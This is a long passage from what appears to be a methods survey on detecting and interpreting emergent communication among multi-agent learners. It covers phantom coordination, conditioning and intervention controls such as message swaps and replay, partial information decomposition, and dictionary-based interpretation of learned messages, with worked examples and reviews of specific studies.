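Greedy pursuers ignore one another, so their score should not depend on their speed, but it rose slightly when they were very slow. Grupen and colleagues call this phantom coordination and traced it to chases at 0.4 of the evader's speed. In one such chase, the pursuers formed a triangle around the evader for 60 steps. Two approached from above and below. Because the arena's edges are joined, the third was equally far from the evader going left or right, so it kept switching direction as the shorter route changed. The evader zigzagged in the middle until a gap opened and it escaped.

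The pursuers' movements were related because all three were reacting to the same evader. A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the evader is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and stays on the same side from one step to the next 90% of the time. Two pursuers ignore each other and head for the evader's side, but each independently goes the wrong way 10% of the time.

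| Measure of one pursuer's effect on the other's next move | What it holds fixed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous coordination | Nothing | 0.20 |
| Transfer entropy | The second pursuer's last move | 0.05 |
| Conditional mutual information | The side the evader is on when the second pursuer moves | 0 |

Transfer entropy removes most, but not all, of the false coordination, because the second pursuer's last move is an imperfect guide to where the evader was and the first pursuer's last move provides more information about that position. The first pursuer's move adds no information only when we condition on the evader's current side.

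Some of the full team's 0.375 bits must therefore be suspect, but it is hard to tell how much. Subtracting the greedy team's score would not work, because a team that surrounds the evader makes it move differently, which changes how closely the pursuers' reactions to it match. This problem does not affect the success rates.

Agents can appear to influence each other even when they have never interacted. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired agents from separate training runs and tested for transfer entropy between them. The usual test shuffles one agent's actions many times and checks whether the real sequence gives higher transfer entropy than the shuffled ones. With a 5% threshold, about 5% of such pairs should be false positives. In the two games they studied, the rates were 100% and 99.95%.

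Training time was a common cause of both agents' actions. Every agent explored less as training went on, so one agent's action indicated how far training had progressed, and therefore what the other agent was likely to do. Shuffling the actions across the whole run removed this relationship, so the real sequence stood out from the shuffled ones. Discarding the period when exploration was changing reduced the false positive rate to 3.05% in one game but only to 11.8% in the other. Shuffling actions only within short blocks of training time reduced it to 5.25% and 5.50%, respectively.

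This correction does not fully solve the problem, since it still gave 9.80% in a version of the first game with four learners. Ignoring small values would not have worked well either. The false values had a median of only 0.012 bits, but they overlapped with values for agents that did affect each other. Researchers measuring communication between trained agents can avoid most of this problem by freezing the policies first, as Grupen and colleagues did.

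### What to hold fixed

To rule out phantom coordination, we should condition on everything the receiver sees except the partner:

I(X; A | V).

X is the partner's position, A is the receiver's action, and V is the rest of what the receiver knows. For a pursuer, V includes the positions of the evader, the third pursuer and itself, along with anything it remembers. A greedy pursuer's heading depends only on V, so this measure is zero for it. V has to include memory because a receiver may act on its memory of where the evader was, and the partner's position may also be a clue to that. If V left memory out, the receiver's action would then be related to the partner's position even if the receiver never looked at the partner. Jaques and colleagues therefore condition on the receiver's internal memory as well as its view.

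Conditioning on the whole state, including the partner, makes the measure zero for every receiver whose policy is deterministic and depends only on the state. The state already fixes such a receiver's action, so the partner's position can't reduce any uncertainty about it. A robot that copies its partner's every move would score zero, the same as one that ignores its partner. The pursuers in Grupen and colleagues' study had deterministic policies and saw the whole state, so this measure would have detected no communication in any of the trained teams.

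Leaving the partner out of the condition avoids this automatic zero, but recorded chases may still not show whether the receiver uses its partner's position. Suppose three pursuers always keep a perfect triangle around the evader. The positions of the receiver, the evader and the third pursuer then determine where the partner is, so conditional mutual information is zero again, even if the receiver steers entirely by its partner. As with the scout's duplicate code, the record cannot show which of two matching sources an agent uses.

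Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish transfer entropy, which is a conditional correlation, from causal effect, which is measured by what changes when someone intervenes. *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022) adds that transfer entropy can approximate the interventional measure if it conditions on the right set of other causes. The perfect triangle shows a limit to this approximation, because no choice of conditioning variables can show what would happen in situations that never occur.

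The solution is to intervene on the partner's position:

1. Take a moment from a recorded chase, and keep everything the receiver sees and remembers except the partner's position.
2. Replace that position with several others that the partner could plausibly have occupied.
3. Run the receiver's policy on each version and note which way it heads.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the substituted positions and the headings.
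5. Repeat for many moments and take the average.

For a deterministic receiver, this is the entropy of the headings. If there are four equally likely positions, and the receiver heads north for two of them and east for the other two, the result is 1 bit. If a greedy pursuer takes the same heading for all four, the result is 0 bits. Headings are continuous, so a researcher would have to group them, perhaps into eight sectors of 45 degrees. The number of bits depends on this grouping and on the choice of substitute positions, so both should be the same for every team in a comparison.

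The intervention should change only what the receiver observes of its partner's position, not the position itself. If the partner actually moved, the evader would swerve, and a greedy pursuer would turn to follow the evader. The partner would have caused that turn through the evader's movement, not because the pursuer saw the partner move. The substitute positions should also resemble ones from training, or the receiver's network may react to the unfamiliar input instead of to its partner.

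Grupen and colleagues did not run this test on their pursuers, but a chapter of Grupen's later dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), uses a similar one in other games. The agents in those games base their actions on human-readable estimates, such as a teammate's position or orientation. Overwriting the estimates about teammates reduced the performance of teams that coordinated, which distinguished them from teams whose agents acted independently. In one coordinating team, both agents relied heavily on which way the other was facing. Grupen's version measures lost performance instead of bits, so it can miss responses that don't affect the task, such as a pursuer turning whenever its partner does without catching more evaders.

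## Separating the effect of messages from the effect of behaviour

An experimenter can test whether a receiver responds to its partner's movements by overwriting what the receiver sees of the partner. If the partner can also send messages, the receiver might be responding to a message, to a movement that conveys the same thing, or to something in the environment that both agents noticed, and a record of play can look the same in all three cases.

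### What causes what

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second while the rest stay fixed. For a single step between two agents that can both talk and be seen, the arrows run:

- from the sender's private information to its message and its movement
- from the surroundings that both agents observe to the message, the movement and the receiver's response
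- from the movement to the response
- from the message to the response, if the receiver is using it

Positive listening is the last arrow, but message and response can be correlated without it if they share a common cause. Under the duplicate code, when the partner watches only the step, that cause is the goal. It can also be something in the surroundings. If a fire alarm makes one robot broadcast a symbol and another head for the exit, the symbol predicts the second robot's movement even if that robot has no radio. Statisticians call this confounding, and it also produced the apparent coordination between pursuers that ignored each other.

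Duplication causes the opposite mistake. If the partner reads the messages but the step conveys the same information, the messages add nothing to a prediction of what the partner will do, so they can look useless even when the partner relies on them completely.

Suppose the scout's step and its message each match the goal with the same probability, and their errors are independent. The table shows what happens as both become more reliable.

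| How often each signal is right | Bits shared by message and choice, if the partner watches only the step | Bits the message adds once the step is known, if the partner reads only the message | Episodes in 1,000 where step and message disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 375 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 180 |
| 99% | 0.86 | 0.14 | 20 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second column describes a partner that ignores the message, and the third describes one that depends on it entirely. When signals are reliable, the simple correlation is high even for the partner that ignores messages, and the conditional measure is low even for the partner that depends on them.

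### Conditioning on the sender's movement

The third column comes from the cheapest control, which needs only recorded play. It measures how far the message helps to predict the receiver's action when the predictor already knows how the sender moved:

I(M; A | S, V).

M is the message, A is the receiver's action, S is the sender's movement so far, and V is everything else the receiver sees and remembers. Lowe and colleagues point out that a measure of influence has to condition on every variable that can affect the receiver's action. This was easy in their matrix games because each round was independent of earlier rounds.

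If V is complete, a positive value is good evidence of listening. A value of zero is much weaker evidence against listening, because all the information comes from episodes in which the sender moved in the same way but sent different messages. When both signals are right 99% of the time, they disagree in about 20 episodes in 1,000, and a researcher can check which signal the partner followed in those 20. When movement completely determines the message, there are no such episodes, and more data won't help.

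S should also end when the receiver responds. Suppose the scout's message makes its partner go left, and the scout then follows. The scout's later movement reveals which way the partner went, so conditioning on that movement makes the message look irrelevant even though the message caused the partner to go left.

### Swapping the message and replaying the movement

Recorded play lacks cases where the sender's message and movement disagree. An experimenter can create them by changing the message and replaying everything else the receiver observes, including the sender's movement. Any systematic change in the receiver's action must then come from the message.

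When researchers replace a message to measure its effect, the result depends on the replacement. They often use zeros, which may disrupt a trained network simply because it never encountered them in training, and this makes messages look more important than they are. A blank can also make messages look less important than they are. If the channel sometimes dropped messages in training, the receiver may have learned to rely on the sender's behaviour when nothing arrives. It would then perform well with a blank even though a false message would make it perform badly.

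A better replacement is a message that the same sender sent in another situation, since it has a familiar form but the wrong content. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) used such swaps on pairs of language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. These agents have no visible behaviour, so messages are the only route to test. The study compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the sender's message about a different problem, and with the sender's message about the current problem.

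On arithmetic word problems, the content of messages helped the smaller of two models, but receiving any message at all hurt it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 percentage points compared with no message, and replacing it with the right one raised accuracy by 5.17, for a net loss of 1.00. On harder mathematics problems, the same model gained 15.00 points from messages, but it still gained 8.33 points when the messages were about other problems. An experimenter who compared real messages only with no message would have attributed the whole gain to communication.

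Zhang and Emu also let the receiver generate its own message about the current problem. On the word problems, the sender's message was no better than the receiver's own (an estimated 2.00 points worse, with a margin of error that included zero). The content was useful, but there is no evidence that it had to come from another agent.

*Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* used a similar replacement with agents that observe each other's effects. Two agents jointly steer a point along a star-shaped curve, and each observes one coordinate precisely, apart from some noise. In the test, each agent used messages it had inferred itself instead of messages from the other agent. Exchanging messages consistently helped when each agent could observe only one coordinate. When each also had a rough view of the other coordinate, the results with and without exchange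 overlapped substantially.

A change in the receiver's action shows that the message had an effect, but not that the receiver understood it. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a stricter test. One agent must give a code that only the other can look up in a table. The researchers change an entry in the table and check whether the answer changes to the new code. The equivalent test for the scout is to check whether a swapped message sends the partner to the side it indicates, rather than just somewhere else.

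Even a familiar message can be unfamiliar in combination with the sender's behaviour. Ideally, the replacement message would come from an episode in which the sender moved in the same way. But if messages perfectly duplicate what the sender's movements convey, no such episode contains a different message, so any informative swap creates a conflict that the receiver never encountered in normal play. How the receiver resolves that conflict is probably the best available evidence of which signal it relies on, though a network's response to a strange input may be partly accidental.

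### Hiding or replacing the movement

The corresponding control for movement keeps the message and changes what the receiver sees of the sender. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) uses this approach to study how alarm spreads through a simulated crowd whose members are language models. They continue to express themselves in every way they can, but in each condition the others perceive only one form of expression. The study calculates how much of the full effect each form retains:

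(effect of this form alone − effect of none) / (effect of all forms − effect of none).

Each form of communication had an effect on its own, but a significantly smaller one than all the forms together. Agents perceived gestures in 31% of their appraisals of the situation and facial expressions in 7%. They panicked 80% of the time after perceiving a gesture and 60% of the time after perceiving a facial expression. Most of the difference between gestures and facial expressions therefore came from how often agents could see them, which a single score for each form would not show.

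These fractions are not each route's share of the total effect. Under the duplicate code, if a partner can use either signal, the message alone retains 100% of the effect, and so does the step alone. Under the combined code, each alone retains 0%. A researcher who tested only one route at a time would conclude that the scout's two signals were both sufficient under the duplicate code and both useless under the combined code.

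Hiding an agent can also lower the score by causing collisions. It is usually better to replace the agent's movement with movement from another episode, provided the replacement also covers visible traces of the movement, such as an open door or a pushed crate. As when messages are replaced, the new movement may conflict with the message in a way the receiver has never encountered.

### Training with and without each route

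All these interventions apply to agents that have finished training. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) shuffled messages between agents finding paths through a shared space, and their success fell. The paper notes that this measures what the trained policies rely on, not what agents could achieve if they had learned without those messages.

To measure how much a channel helps agents that can adapt, researchers have to train separate teams. The full design has four conditions: with and without a channel, each with the agents visible and invisible to one another. Jain, Weihs and colleagues (2019) used this design in *Two Body Problem* with two agents that had to find a television in a realistic simulated room, stand far enough apart and lift it at the same moment. Messages and visibility each helped alone, and having both helped more.

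In the scout's game, the best possible scores are easy to work out.

| | Partner can see the scout | Partner cannot see the scout |
|---|---|---|
| With a channel | 100% | 100% |
| Without a channel | 100% | 50% |

The channel adds 50 points when the scout is invisible and none when it is visible, because a visible scout can use the movement code instead. A team with a visible scout can therefore do without the channel, but it may still use the messages when it has one.

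Imitation learning can reduce this problem. The agents that steered a point along a curve learned by copying expert demonstrations, so those without a communication channel had no reward for making their movements more informative. They could still use any information in the ordinary movements.

Separate training also confuses the value of a channel with the difficulty of learning to use it. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), agents that shared a reward could exchange symbols that had no direct effect on the reward, proposals for dividing a set of items, or both. Proposals are environment actions because they can determine the division. Agents with only symbols did best. Agents with both did about as well as those with only proposals, even though they could have communicated through symbols alone. The researchers suspect that training got stuck because proposals already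 had a meaning in the game and symbols did not. Comparing agents that had both with agents that had only proposals would have wrongly suggested that symbols had little value.

### Replacing the partner

Cross-play can reveal private codes in messages as well as in Hanabi hints. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to find the more valuable of two items and pick it up together. Pairs that had trained together succeeded in 98.7% of episodes. But each agent had learned to understand its partner's messages and not its own, so the rate fell to 6.5% when the researchers paired an agent with a copy of itself.

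The agents could not see each other, so messages are the most likely explanation for this result. But a new partner may have different movement habits as well as a different language. For example, two copies of an agent might each wait for the other to act, and fail even if they understood every message. When agents can see each other, they may also fail because the new partner misreads movements.

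*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) combines this control with a silence control. It tests both agents that trained together and mismatched pairs, first with the learned messages and then with a silence symbol in their place. If messages help only the original pairs, the benefit probably depends on a shared code. General differences in skill or movement affect a mismatched pair with or without messages, so they largely cancel out in the comparison.

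A more precise version would give the receiver its usual partner's movements and a stranger's messages, and then the reverse. This would show which of the two codes the receiver depends on, which replacing the whole partner can't do. Replacing the receiver doesn't show how the old one worked either, because a new receiver that follows the scout's step will do perfectly with a scout that uses the duplicate code, even if the scout's previous partner read only the messages.

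### Direct and total effects

The graph for a single step becomes more complicated in a longer episode. A message changes the receiver's action, and the sender sees that action and changes its next movement and message in response. The first message therefore affects the receiver both directly and through the sender's later movements and messages.

Let Y be some outcome, such as whether the partner reaches the goal. Let m be the original message, m′ a replacement, and z the sender's later movements and messages as recorded. Writing do(·) for a variable that an experimenter sets by hand, the two effects are

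total = E[Y | do(m′)] − E[Y | do(m)]

direct = E[Y | do(m′, z)] − E[Y | do(m, z)].

For the total effect, the sender is free to react. For the direct effect, the experimenter replays its original behaviour whatever the receiver does.

The effect of changing a message can depend greatly on whether the sender can react to the change. Suppose a scout in a corridor says "left", sees its partner set off correctly, and then stands still and sends nothing more. An experimenter changes the message to "right". If the scout can react, it sees its partner going the wrong way and corrects it, and the partner arrives two steps late. If the experimenter replays the scout's original behaviour, the partner goes to the wrong end and never finds the goal. The message looks almost dispensable in the first test and essential in the second. Both results are correct, since the first shows that the team can recover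 from a false message and the second shows that the receiver follows messages.

A message can also have a large total effect that comes mostly through the sender's later movements. If the scout's message gets the partner to open a door, the scout can walk through and stand beside some treasure, where the partner joins it. Replaying the same movements with a different message would show the scout walking through a closed door. Replay becomes less credible the longer it continues, so direct effects are best measured over the next step or two.

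Subtracting a message's direct effect from its total effect does not always give the part that passes through later behaviour, because the message's effect may depend on the movement that accompanies it, as in the combined code. An experimenter can instead let the sender react only through messages or only through movement. In the corridor, replaying the scout's silence while letting it move would show whether it can correct the partner by movement alone. The number of messages the experimenter changes also matters, because a sender that repeats itself can easily correct a single swapped message.

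### The controls applied to the scout

The next table shows the results of the controls for each of the scout's codes. Each swap replaces the message or step with one from a randomly chosen episode and keeps the goal and the other signal the same. Under the duplicate code, the partner may read only the message, watch only the step, or use both and guess when they disagree.

| Code | Bits the message adds to a prediction of the partner's choice, given the step | Score after swapping the message | Score after swapping the step | Best score after retraining without a channel |
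|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message code | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Movement code | 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Duplicate code, partner reads the message | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicate code, partner watches the step | 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Duplicate code, partner uses both | 0 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Combined code | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

For the duplicate code, conditioning and retraining give the same results for all three partners, and so would any other analysis of recorded play, so only the swaps show which route the partner uses.

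Both swaps are necessary because swapping the message alone halves the score under the message code, under the combined code, and for one of the duplicate-code partners. Swapping the step as well identifies the combined code, the only case in which the partner needs both signals. Conditioning then distinguishes the message code from the duplicate code with a partner that reads messages. The partner responds to interventions identically in these two cases, which differ in whether the scout's step was informative.

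### Visibility and controls in recent evaluations

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use some of these controls, but rarely all of them. Three of these studies show how much the conclusions depend on which controls the researchers chose.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues made their agents invisible to one another by default to exclude implicit communication. This precaution is sensible but incomplete, because two agents cannot occupy the same square. An agent that tries to enter an apparently empty square and fails to move can infer that its partner is there.

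They also trained teams without a channel, some visible and some not. They tested the agents only when both items had high values, so that the agents could not guess the better item from a single extreme value.

| | Agents visible | Agents invisible |
|---|---|---|
| With a channel | Not reported | 85% |
| Without a channel | 60% | 40% |

These results support the conclusion that messages help agents that cannot see each other. They also show that visibility helps agents that cannot talk, but the 20-point gain need not come from signals about the items' values. Both agents have to pick up the item at the same time, which is easier if each can see when the other has arrived. The researchers suggest that this is why teams that could neither see each other nor talk did so badly.

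The missing condition would show what messages add when agents can also watch each other. If the two gains added up, the score would be 40 + 45 + 20 = 105%, which is impossible, so the benefits must overlap at least slightly. The true score could be anywhere from the score with messages alone to nearly perfect.

The researchers also found that successful episodes lasted about six steps for teams that could talk or see each other, and five for teams that could do neither. They infer that communicating agents spend extra steps on signalling. This inference is less secure, because teams that can do neither may succeed mainly when the items happen to be close, and those episodes would be short anyway.

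Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, tested two agents that could see each other and had to occupy different goals on a six-by-six grid. Each could send one bit per step. In the main test of these messages, both agents knew the positions of everything. One agent moved up 13.54% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.53% after a 1, which the researchers interpret as evidence that messages influence the recipient. Confounding could also produce this correlation, because the sender's message and the receiver's move could both depend on where the goals were.

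They then fixed every message at 0 in the trained team. Because 0 is one of the two ordinary symbols, this avoids unfamiliar blanks, but it changes nothing at steps where the sender would have sent 0 anyway. Success fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and from 31.89% to 30.26% when agents could see only nearby objects. The paper concludes that the agents actively use the messages, but it gives no margins of error. Distinguishing the first drop from chance variation would take roughly 12,000 independent test episodes per condition, and the second about 6,000.

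The small drop supports the conclusion that the trained teams could manage almost as well without informative messages, but it does not show that the agents ignored the messages. Each agent could see where its teammate was going, at least when the teammate was close, and might have recovered from a false message. Changing one message while holding all positions fixed, then examining the next action, would settle whether the messages had a direct effect.

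Hill and colleagues also trained teams on larger grids where agents saw only nearby objects. On a ten-by-ten grid, teams without a channel scored 0.0%, those with one-bit messages scored 30.8%, and those that sent summaries of their plans scored 99.9%. As the researchers describe the task, it can be solved without communication. Agents know their own coordinates and have 200 steps. If both walked the same fixed loop through all 100 squares and each stopped at the first goal that the other was not occupying, they would succeed within about 100 steps. The researchers take the 0.0% score as evidence that the task requires communication, but it shows only that the teams without a channel did not learn a solution like this one.

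The comparison between the two kinds of message is also hard to interpret. The planning agents had a more elaborate network and sent up to 24 bits per step instead of one. Training them to produce plans also trained the layers that chose their moves, so they might have acted better even if no other agent had received the plans. The paper reports no test that changes these messages in a trained team. The planning agents clearly learned the task far better, but it is unclear how much of this was due to their messages.

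*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) reports the best-controlled of the three evaluations. Two simulated robots searched for a patch of food that each could detect only by driving over it. Their infrared sensors had a range of 7 cm in an arena a metre wide, so they could barely sense each other. Each could emit a one-bit signal whose direction and strength the other could detect.

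In one evolutionary run, robots emitted the signal in 96.3% of the steps they spent on the food and 1.3% of the others. This is a combined code, because the partner needs two pieces of information to find the food. It learns that the sender is on food from the decision to emit, and where the sender is from the direction of the signal. As with the blue lights of Mitri's robots, the decision is explicit and the sender's location is implicit.

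Montes-Gonzalez tested each team on the same 100 episodes with the signal working normally, with it switched off, and with it arriving from a random direction. The last condition removes the implicit part of the communication but keeps the explicit part. The table shows the average fraction of an episode that a robot spent on the food.

| Run | Normal | Off | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals when on food | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
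| Signals almost constantly when off food | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 |
| Never signals | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 |

The robots in the first two runs clearly used the direction. In the first, a false direction did more harm than silence because it sent the receiver to the wrong place. In the second, silence did more harm, but the paper rightly treats that figure with caution because these robots had evolved with a nearly constant signal and may have been unable to cope without one. The random-direction test is more reliable here. No condition kept the true direction but scrambled the signal's timing, so the study does not separately measure how much the receiver depends on the sender's decision to signal.

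The robots that never signalled did about as well as the others, so comparing only the scores of teams with and without a working signal would have shown no benefit, even though two of the three teams depended heavily on it. A team can also depend on its signal and still do worse than one that never signals. In a larger arena, robots that signalled almost constantly scored 0.229, less than the 0.387 of a team that never signalled, yet switching their signal off reduced their score to 0.082. A team that signalled on food scored 0.551.

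In another run, each robot had a compass that pointed to the food. Signalling disappeared, and performance was the same in all three test conditions. Montes-Gonzalez concludes that communication disappears when the receiver can get the information another way. This is plausible, but it rests on a single run, and one in three runs without a compass also ended with no signalling.

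## What a learned message means when behaviour also informs

Researchers usually interpret a learned message by compiling a dictionary. They record many episodes, sort them by the symbol the sender used, and look for what the situations under each symbol have in common. If the goal was on the left every time the scout sent 0, they write "left" beside 0. Formally, the entry for a message m is the distribution p(x | m), where x is the fact they suspect the message is about.

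For the scout's four codes, the method gives these entries.

| Code | Entry for 0 | Entry for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Message code | Goal left, 100% | Goal right, 100% |
| Movement code | Goal left 50%, right 50% | Never sent |
| Duplicate code | Goal left, 100% | Goal right, 100% |
| Combined code | Goal left 50%, right 50% | Goal left 50%, right 50% |

The message code and the duplicate code get identical dictionaries, although the partner can see the answer in the scout's step only with the duplicate code. The combined code's entries look like noise, even though the partner needs the messages.

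### Three ways behaviour defeats a dictionary

A message can repeat what the sender's movement already shows. "0 means left" then correctly describes when the scout sends 0, but a partner that has seen the scout's step learns nothing from the message.

A message can also matter only in some situations. Suppose the scout uses the duplicate code, and a wall hides its step from the partner in one episode out of five. The message adds one bit in those episodes and nothing in the others, so it adds 0.2 bits on average. The dictionary would be the same if the wall were always there or never there. To notice the difference, researchers have to sort the episodes by what the partner could see.

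A message may have meaning only in combination with a movement. Under the combined code, for example, 0 means "same side as my step". Researchers can find this meaning if they analyse the step and the message as a pair, or if they test for "same side as the step" directly. They will find nothing if they test only for "left" and "right". Similarly, in the binning strategy, only a controller with its own observation can tell which grid point "red" refers to.

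Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a method that separates these cases. Partial information decomposition splits what two sources convey about a target into four parts. For the scout's message M, step S and goal G,

I(M, S; G) = redundant + unique to M + unique to S + synergistic.

The redundant part is available from either source, and the synergistic part only from both together. Each of the scout's codes conveys exactly one bit. The whole bit is unique to the message in one code, unique to the step in another, redundant in the duplicate code, and synergistic in the combined code.

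The split is less clear when signals are unreliable. Mutual information gives only three equations for the four parts, so researchers must add a definition of redundancy, and they disagree about which to use. One common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts that the two sources each convey alone. Suppose the step and the message each match the goal 75% of the time, with independent errors. Each conveys 0.19 bits alone, and together they convey 0.33. This definition counts 0.19 bits as redundant and 0.14 as synergistic, although neither signal copies the other. Riedl and Rosas warn that the definition may not suit non-Gaussian variables, for which it gives only an upper bound on redundancy.

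### Four accounts of meaning

Using a dictionary assumes that a message means what the sender saw. It could instead mean what the sender is about to do (the idea behind speaker consistency), what the receiver does in response, or what the receiver comes to believe. These accounts treat the scout's message 0 differently.

| The meaning of a message is... | If the message repeats the step | If a wall sometimes hides the step | If the message needs the step |
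|---|---|---|---|
| what the sender saw | "Goal left" | "Goal left", wall or no wall | Nothing |
| what the sender will do | "I step left" | "I step left", wall or no wall | Nothing |
| what the receiver does, given what else it sees | "Go left", which the step alone would predict | Predicts the choice only when the wall hides the step | "Follow the scout" |
| what the receiver could believe, given what else it sees | "Goal left", which it would believe anyway | Changes the belief only when the wall hides the step | The correct side, every time |

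The two accounts that describe only the sender fail in all three cases. The other two do better because they include what else the receiver sees.

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, developed the belief account in order to translate agents' messages into English. Let x be what the sender knows and v be what the receiver sees for itself. After message m, the receiver's belief about x should be

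β(m, v) = p(m | x) p(x, v) / Σ p(m | x′) p(x′, v).

This applies Bayes' rule to a message in the same way as to an observed action. Two messages have the same meaning if they lead to the same belief in every context where they occur. To measure how far a translation is from preserving meaning, the researchers calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs that a message and its translation lead to (zero if they are identical, and larger the more they differ) and average it over contexts.

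They chose to match beliefs rather than responses because of cases like this one. A sender has to tell a receiver about one of three shapes, and the receiver has to pull the lever, marked "large" or "small", that matches the shape's size. The sender's language has a word for each shape, but the receiver's has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The hexagon is large and has many sides. Of the other two shapes, one is large with few sides and one is small with many. Translating by response turns "hexagon" into "few", which reliably makes the receiver pull the right lever but also makes it believe, falsely, that the shape has few sides. Translating by belief gives "many", which is true but may lead the receiver to pull the wrong lever.

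Performance is therefore somewhat lower under the belief account, but Andreas and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. In a simplified game with one message, one action and rewards between 0 and 1, a rational receiver loses at most √(2D) in average reward, where D is the average divergence. If D is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2.

This approach can interpret the combined code only if x includes both the scout's step and the goal. If x is just the goal, p(m | x) is one half for both messages, and the formula returns the same 50% belief as the ordinary dictionary. With duplicated information, the formula gives the correct belief but doesn't show whether it came from the message or the behaviour. Comparing β(m, v) with p(x | v), the belief the receiver would have had without the message, shows what the message added. The average divergence between them is the conditional mutual information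 I(X; M | V), which is zero for the duplicate code.

The formula also describes what an ideal reasoner could conclude, not what a particular network does, so a partner that never reads the messages gets the same β as one that depends on them. Hill and colleagues' agents moved differently after a 0 than after a 1, so the response account would give each symbol a meaning, even though blanking the messages hardly changed the team's success.

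Andreas and colleagues tested their method on games including a driving game, in which two cars had to reach their destinations without colliding. They collected nearly 400 games between people, with more than 2,000 messages, to learn what English phrases imply about a driver's situation. In one test, a listener received a translated message and had to say which of two situations it came from. The table shows how often the listener was right in the driving game. A model fitted to people's messages stood in for the human listener, and it agreed with real people's judgments 77% of the time.

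| Translation method | Agent's message, human listener | Human's message, agent listener |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | 50% | 50% |
| Phrase most often used in the same situations | 45% | 45% |
| Phrase that produces the closest belief | 57% | 61% |

The second row, essentially the ordinary dictionary, did no better than chance. Matching beliefs did better, but still far below the 85% that agents achieved with each other's messages. Pairs completed 67% of games with either method and still completed 64% with random translations, so completing a game is weak evidence that the drivers understood each other.

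The cars could not see each other, so this experiment did not test the method in a setting where both behaviour and messages convey information. For simplicity, the researchers also estimated p(m | x) without the sender's memory of earlier steps. A message meaning "the same way as last time" would have been unreadable for the same reason as the combined code.

### A navigator that can see the goal

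Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, interpreted messages in a more realistic setting and then tested when the receiver used them. A navigator moved through simulated homes, looking for coloured cylinders in a given order. It knew the colour of its current goal but saw only what was in front of it. The other agent, the oracle, had no body but had a map showing every cylinder and the navigator's position and heading. It did not know which cylinder the navigator was looking for. The agents exchanged two rounds of messages before each move.

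They clearly needed the channel. When there were three goals, the navigator found 26% of them alone and 70% with the oracle's help, the same as a single agent that had the map. When random messages replaced the real ones throughout, the figure was 24%. (These results are for messages that mixed two learned "words" in varying proportions. Agents that sent unrestricted pairs of numbers found 63%.)

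Patel and colleagues grouped the word mixtures into three symbols, depending on whether one word, the other or neither dominated. The navigator's first message indicated the colour of its goal, though only roughly. It sent one symbol for red, white or black and another for the remaining five colours. The oracle replied with the goal's location relative to the navigator:

- symbol 1: behind, or otherwise out of view
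- symbol 2: close, in front
- symbol 3: further away, in front

A classifier that knew the goal's relative position predicted the oracle's symbol correctly about 89% of the time, so this dictionary describes the sender well. The choice of x matters because "close, in front" refers to different places on the map depending on where the navigator is and which way it faces. A dictionary of map positions would have been much harder to read. However, the researchers had made relative positions an easy choice for the agents by centring and rotating the oracle's map to match the navigator's view.

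The navigator also moved forward more often after some symbols than others, 44% of the time after symbol 1, 52% after symbol 2 and 63% after symbol 3. Patel and colleagues interpret this as a response to the messages. But symbols 2 and 3 mostly describe goals that the navigator can see for itself, so it might have moved forward only because of what it saw.

Two further tests suggest that it did. In one, the oracle sent random messages whenever the goal was in view, and overall performance did not change. In the other, the researchers put a false goal in the scene without adding it to the oracle's map. The navigator then found only 29% of its goals, even though the oracle's information was correct. Patel and colleagues conclude that the navigator ignores the oracle once it can see the goal. The false-goal test is particularly convincing because sight and messages conflicted, and the navigator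 apparently followed sight.

The oracle thus used two of its three symbols mainly when the navigator didn't need them. The crude dictionary entry for the third, "behind, or otherwise out of view", covers most of the situations where the messages mattered. Someone with only the dictionary would probably think the two more detailed entries were the most useful.

The navigator's movements may also have informed the oracle. When two goals had colours that shared a symbol, the oracle couldn't tell from the navigator's message which one the navigator wanted. The oracle's replies then matched the current goal's position less closely, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 84% to 76%. Patel and colleagues did not test whether the navigator's heading gave the oracle a clue in these cases.

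### Compiling a dictionary automatically

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, automate much of the work of compiling a dictionary. Their algorithm takes messages of several symbols, along with a list of attributes of the images that the sender was describing:

1. Group the images by the value of one attribute, such as the first shape, and collect the messages for each group.
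2. In each group, find the positions in the message where the symbol is always the same.
3. If several positions vary together, treat them as a unit.
4. Discard any position that has the same symbol in every group.

This leaves a list of rules that link patterns of symbols to attributes. The attributes can include more abstract ones, such as whether both shapes are filled.

The researchers trained ten senders and ten receivers on referential games with two sets of images. Each image in one set showed two simple shapes, with the second in one of four positions relative to the first. Receivers picked the right image only 24% to 36% of the time, depending on how the networks processed the images. The algorithm found 6 to 10 rules per sender. In the version with 24% accuracy, seven of the ten symbols in a message never changed. When the other three were all symbol 10, both shapes were filled.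 No rule involved the shapes' relative position, so the senders had apparently not learned to convey it.

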